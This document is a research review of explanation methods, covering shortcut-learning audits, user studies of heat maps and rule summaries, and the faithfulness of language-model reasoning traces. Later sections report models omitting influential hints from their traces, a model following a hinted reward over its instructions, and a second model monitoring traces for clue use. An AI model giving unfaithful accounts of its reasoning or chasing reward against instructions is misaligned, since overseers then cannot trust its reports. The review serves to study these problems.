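More recent work automates more of the process. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions and ranks the regions by their total attribution across a dataset. It then tests whether the rankings from three related models correlate. This produces a *p*-value for a suspected shortcut and indicates where in the images it lies, so the auditor no longer has to rely on a visual impression of the maps.

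*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that pooling attributions across a dataset in this way assumes the shortcut contributes in the same place in every image. If a hospital's label appeared in different corners of different images, its attribution would be spread over several regions and might not stand out in any of them. The paper instead studies how a model's reliance on shortcuts varies between images, although it still starts from sensitive attributes that the auditor already knows.

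Grouping explanations by meaning avoids the problem of location. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) isolated the parts of each recording that explained a classifier's decision. Several AI models described these parts in words, and a language model extracted the recurring concepts for a person to review. The procedure reliably uncovered shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. However, the researchers had built the datasets with and without such correlations, so the study tested the procedure against known answers and did not discover a fault in a product.

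Pooling also can't recover information that none of the explanations contain. Bacha and George (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, 2025) trace a prediction back to particular regions of particular training images. They report that this exposed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution methods missed.

Audits may be most valuable for models that many products share. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used explanation methods to show that models trained without labelled examples often rely on the wrong features. Developers build other systems on such models, so a fault in one could spread to many diagnostic tools.

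### Faults nobody suspects

The horse tags and the letters on the X-rays were visible in the images the researchers examined. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered an engineer who receives a faulty model and does not know what is wrong with it. In one test, a model estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and every training image of a child before puberty carried a hospital's tag. In other versions, a striped pattern or a blurred background replaced the tag.

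An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the tag can make heat maps for X-rays that have one. These maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is identical and anything above 0.75 counts as high. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without one, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty model's maps of untagged X-rays with a sound model's. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown fault. Their figures are less clear-cut, because they count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different maps for the two models. But an engineer seldom has a sound copy of the model for comparison,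 and nothing in a map of an untagged X-ray would suggest that tags were the problem.

The methods also raised false alarms. When the researchers showed tagged X-rays to the sound model, which ignored the tag, the maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the tag-only map. An auditor who took a highlighted tag as proof that the model relied on it might reject a good model.

These results are less discouraging for audits that pool maps from a whole dataset. A fifth of the horse pictures had tags, so anyone who clustered all the maps was likely to find them. Pooling would not help with a fault that leaves no visible mark, like the blur, or one that is absent from the auditor's data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods and suggests that some may detect unknown spurious correlations. But even if the explanations of faulty and sound models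 differ measurably, a person who sees only the faulty model's explanations may not notice anything wrong.

### Whether people reject a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues tested what people would notice by asking 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious features. The table shows the median ratings.

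| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who received the warning and saw TCAV's explanations rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defined in advance, such as the tag. The result fits Ghassemi's point that catching bias requires knowing both how models work and which biases the data contain.

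The paper calls the methods ineffective when users get no warning, but the results in the table are slightly more favorable. People without explanations gave the faulty model the same median rating as the sound one. People with heat maps rated it a point lower, so the maps seem to have made them more cautious, but not enough to reject it.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps. With maps based on plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. Most participants who rated the faulty model said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended it.

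They rejected other faulty models more firmly, including one whose last layer the researchers had scrambled, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps added little for those faults. The researchers caution that people may depend less on predictions in subjects they know less well than dogs. A model that relies on a spurious feature is harder to catch from its predictions, because they can be right until the model is shown pictures without the feature.

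### Data scientists who explained the fault away

Professionals with the right tools can also overlook a fault. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used a model designed to be readable without post-hoc explanations. Both tools could explain the prediction for a single person and the model as a whole.

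The researchers built in six common problems, and participants identified 2.5 of them on average. For example, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, to imitate a common way of filling in missing data. This produced a sharp spike in the predictions at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

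That participant was using the readable model, so an unfaithful explanation did not cause the mistake. The chart showed the fault plainly, but the participant accepted it as a fact about income. Participants did better on another problem, with eight of the 11 recognising that explanations of 20 misclassified people were not enough to work out how to improve the model. Everyone had a tool, so the experiment can't show whether people would have found fewer problems without one.

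In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues gave about half of them explanations with scrambled feature names, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it, and few in either group said anything looked suspicious. Across both groups, only 18.3% rated the model as unready for deployment.

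### Faults that averages hide

Pooling can hide a fault if the auditor looks only at an average. Suppose a model relies mostly on the lungs in 950 X-rays but on a label in the corner in another 50, all from one ward. With invented figures, the shares of attribution might look like this:

| X-rays | Number | Lungs | Label | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most wards | 950 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| One ward | 50 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
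| All | 1,000 | 67% | 4% | 29% |

An auditor who saw only the bottom row would probably ignore the label. Clustering might separate the 50 maps because they look alike, but only if the auditor has collected enough X-rays from that ward. Overall accuracy can hide the same fault. If the model is right for 92% of the 950 patients and 60% of the other 50, its overall accuracy is still 90.4%. Measuring accuracy for each ward would expose the problem without using explanations, but only if someone thought to divide the results that way.

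Okeson and colleagues found a milder version of this with real data. In a model that predicted income, capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP score but second by range (the gap between a feature's highest and lowest scores), because they had a very large effect on the predictions for a few people. Capital gains had the third-highest mean absolute score but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people.

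The researchers then showed seven developers the usual ranking, followed by four rankings based on different summaries of the same scores. Several developers used disagreements between the rankings as clues. One found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible reading that probably meant the values were missing or wrong. The developers also became less sure that they understood the model, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. Charts of every person's scores had been on the screen from the start but had not prevented overconfidence. Some developers doubted they would have time to compare several rankings at work.

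A better summary of SHAP scores still could not reveal a feature that affects the output but has a score of zero for every patient. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg proved that such a feature can exist.

### A description that leaves out race

Some global explanations imitate the whole model with a few readable rules instead of pooling local explanations. Developers usually judge these rules by fidelity, the share of cases in which they give the same answer as the model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed that rules with high fidelity can still hide a serious fault.

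In one study, researchers built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime, and wrote three sets of rules that imitated it. Law students who knew something about bail decisions saw either the model or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
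|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules without any of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with criminal history but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The 41 students were split into four groups, so each percentage is based on only about ten people, but the differences are very large. The misleading rules matched the model's answers because they used other features that correlate with race and gender. For the same reason, checking the rules against thousands more defendants of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. An auditor could have found it by changing only a defendant's race and rerunning the model.

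Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore several explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. It also worked because the students could ask about race, an option that a company could withhold if it wanted to hide the fault.

### Reports from users

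Cinà and colleagues proposed that doctors who spot an odd explanation could report it and so expose faults that affect the whole model. There seems to be no well-documented case of this. The nearest example is the horse tag, which researchers discovered by reading individual heat maps. But they could also compare the two models, search the whole collection and edit the pictures. A doctor who saw a highlighted corner would have needed someone else to do this.

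The lack of a published case is only weak evidence against the idea. Companies have little reason to publicise such reports, and a developer might fix a fault without recording how a user had noticed it. To test the idea fairly, a hospital would have to keep the explanations, record which ones doctors questioned, and give someone enough access to the model to test the complaints.

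## Explanations written by language models

If a heat map highlights an empty corner, a doctor can see that it looks wrong and report it. But a chatbot explains its answers in fluent prose, much as a knowledgeable person would, so even a false explanation may contain nothing that looks wrong.

An explanation written by a language model can be one of three kinds of text. The first is the reasoning trace, or chain-of-thought, that many recent models write before they answer. The second is a summary of that trace, which is often all that users see. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary instead of the trace. The third is a justification written after the answer, either by the model that produced the answer or by a different one. Only the trace can have influenced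 the answer, because the other two come after it.

Researchers often treat chain-of-thought traces as showing how a model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought regarded it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

### Why fluent text persuades

People like long and detailed explanations, and developers train models on people's preferences. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is why chatbots explain their answers by default. Raters can see whether an explanation is clear and convincing, but they can't see the computation behind the answer. Training on their ratings can therefore make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

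*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the concepts that most affected a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mentioned. It found that explanations could be plausible but unfaithful, and warned that such explanations can make users overconfident.

Kim and colleagues also found that users easily mistake an explanation of why an answer is right for an explanation of how the model reached it. Of 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT, nine believed its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it reached its answers.

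### Right and wrong answers to exam problems

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues tested this with maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves.

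Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups also saw, respectively, the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer.

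| Explanation shown | Answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument in favour | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
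| Arguments on both sides | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper calls the second column "false trust". The share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from the first two columns. Out of 100 answers, 50 were wrong. People who saw no explanation accepted 57.3 answers, and 47.3% of those, or 27.1, were wrong. They therefore accepted 27.1 of the 50 wrong answers, or 54.2%. The paper's tables do not match exactly, so these figures could be off by about a point.

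Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and increase false trust. Their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw the trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often and wrong answers no more often. Only the argument in favour of the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points, and it raised acceptance of right answers much more.

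False trust, as the paper measures it, was highest in the group that received no explanation. A footnote attributes this to the participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups came from the same population.

People shown arguments on both sides did best overall, as the paper reports, because they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and this group accepted only about seven fewer of them than the group given no explanation. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points, and possibly more, because each person made several judgements.

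The best format also depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, those who saw traces would judge about 72% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for those who saw both sides.

The participants' ratings are more worrying. A different model had written the arguments in favour. It had been told to explain why the answer was correct and had no information about how DeepSeek R1 had reached it. Yet when asked after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer, participants said yes for 83.0% of these arguments but only 56.5% of the traces.

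People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged 55.8% of the answers correctly in the first case and 66.7% in the second. Feeling that they understood therefore went with accepting the answer more often, but not with judging it more accurately.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment with material that was easier to check. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot answered half of the questions wrongly. Some of its responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

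| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted many wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as they often had with earlier kinds of AI. Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in wrong answers accepted.

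This fits Fok and Weld's view that people benefit when they can verify the answer itself. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, though more careful people may have been more likely to click. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's links.

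Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's people, but the populations it listed, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share roughly half. Even though these three explanations disproved their own answers, people accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

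False explanations may be easier to notice next to better ones. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people judged headlines that language models suggested for news articles. Some came with explanations that the researchers had told the model to make false. People's trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between types of explanation when they rated one response at a time, but they placed the deliberately false explanations lower when they ranked responses side by side.

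Sharma and colleagues point out that users normally see one response at a time. But their study measured self-reported trust, and a headline has no single right answer. Nobody knew whether the ordinary explanations were faithful, so people may also have been detecting poor reasons rather than unfaithful ones.

### Reading one trace

A trace may at least describe the reasoning that produced the answer, but people may misread it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which sentences in a trace affected later ones. To find out which did, they removed one sentence at a time, had the model generate the later sentence again, and checked whether its meaning changed.

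Eighty people with university degrees tried to pick the sentence that mattered from four options, in 50 questions about simple maths problems. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

In one trace, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that gave the same distance made no difference. The sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" mattered instead.

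The example also shows a limit of the test. The original question also gave the distance, so the model could still find it after the researchers removed the sentence. If a fact appears twice, the test counts each mention as irrelevant, even though the model may need the fact. The result is strong evidence that readers cannot predict what deleting a sentence will do, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the overall reasoning. Levy and colleagues recommend investigating traces instead of taking them at face value.

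### What traces leave out

Researchers can measure omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete trace should mention the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces acknowledging it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Across the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's or an expert's opinion. An earlier study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

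These percentages depend partly on how mentions are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on which part of the output is checked. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information in their answers. A simpler explanation may be that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will often not learn that the hint changed it.

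Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in models' answers to standard questions. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes a trace incomplete, which is different from making it unfaithful. Any short text has to omit most of what happens in a large network. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. The distinction matters to researchers who compare methods, but an explanation in which every sentence was accurate would still be of little use to a loan applicant if it omitted the factor that caused the refusal.

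### Reading many traces

Researchers can still learn a good deal about a model from incomplete traces. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares a trace to a scratchpad. A model doesn't need to write down the easy steps, but it has to write something when a step is too hard to do without writing.

METR gave models maths problems they could not solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out. Of the 21,272 traces in which the model needed to write out its reasoning to use the clue, only three plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

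A made-up example from the same work shows how a trace can be both misleading and informative. The clue is "7 + 8 × 2". According to the trace, a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2, and the next step adds 7. The trace is false about where the numbers came from, but readers can still see the calculation.

The finding is reassuring only about complicated reasoning. A tendency to favour younger patients might be simple enough to affect a decision without appearing in the trace. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

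Another model, reading the traces, detected 99.3% of the cases in which the first model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the traces where there was no clue. If only 1% of 10,000 traces involved a clue, the detector would flag about 99 real cases and 376 false ones, so any single flag would have only about a one-in-five chance of being correct. A researcher who read all 475 flagged traces would still find nearly every real case.

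Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a similar contrast in explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a form of forward simulation in which five language models, rather than people, made the predictions. For example, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. The five predictors then guessed what it would decide about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it.

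The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for instance, the normalised gain would be 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations were more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contained some information about the model that an outsider could not work out from its answer.

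But between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader could not have foreseen this from the first explanation, because the principle sounds reasonable and fits the decision.

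Pooling the explanations showed where they tended to fail. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the second person had a different level of education from the first. Differences in sex or race barely changed that risk. The predictors were not people, who might read the explanations less carefully or use them differently.

### Putting internal states into words

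Newer methods try to describe a model's internal state directly. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer questions about these numbers in ordinary English. The answers are hard to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that such a model may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, so it could answer correctly without revealing anything a person couldn't learn by reading the text.

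*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a model. One describes an activation in a few short passages, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains that researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes.

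Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes and repeated claims rather than relying on single claims. Their descriptions often contained false details, such as a reference to a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more accurate, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. The researchers could test this advice only on claims about the text, not on claims about the model's reasoning.

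Reading such descriptions helped researchers trace a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In five conversations, the descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model began writing in it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They later found such examples in the training data, which confirmed the suspicion independently of the descriptions.

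More training may not make the descriptions more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as training continued. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) tested other models and found that the standard method produced more unsupported details with further training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do. Chen proposes a different training signal that keeps this gain in usefulness and slows the growth of unsupported details.

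Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is true. A false description can identify an activation too, just as the name "Christmas rose" identifies a plant that isn't a rose.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to give an odd number, although its instructions indicated a reward for even ones. It usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of its activation so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the edit back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which they took as evidence that the description had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result shows only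 that the activation affected the choice. The activation might encode a belief about the reward, a copy of the instructions or just a tendency towards even numbers, and the edit could have had the same effect in each case.
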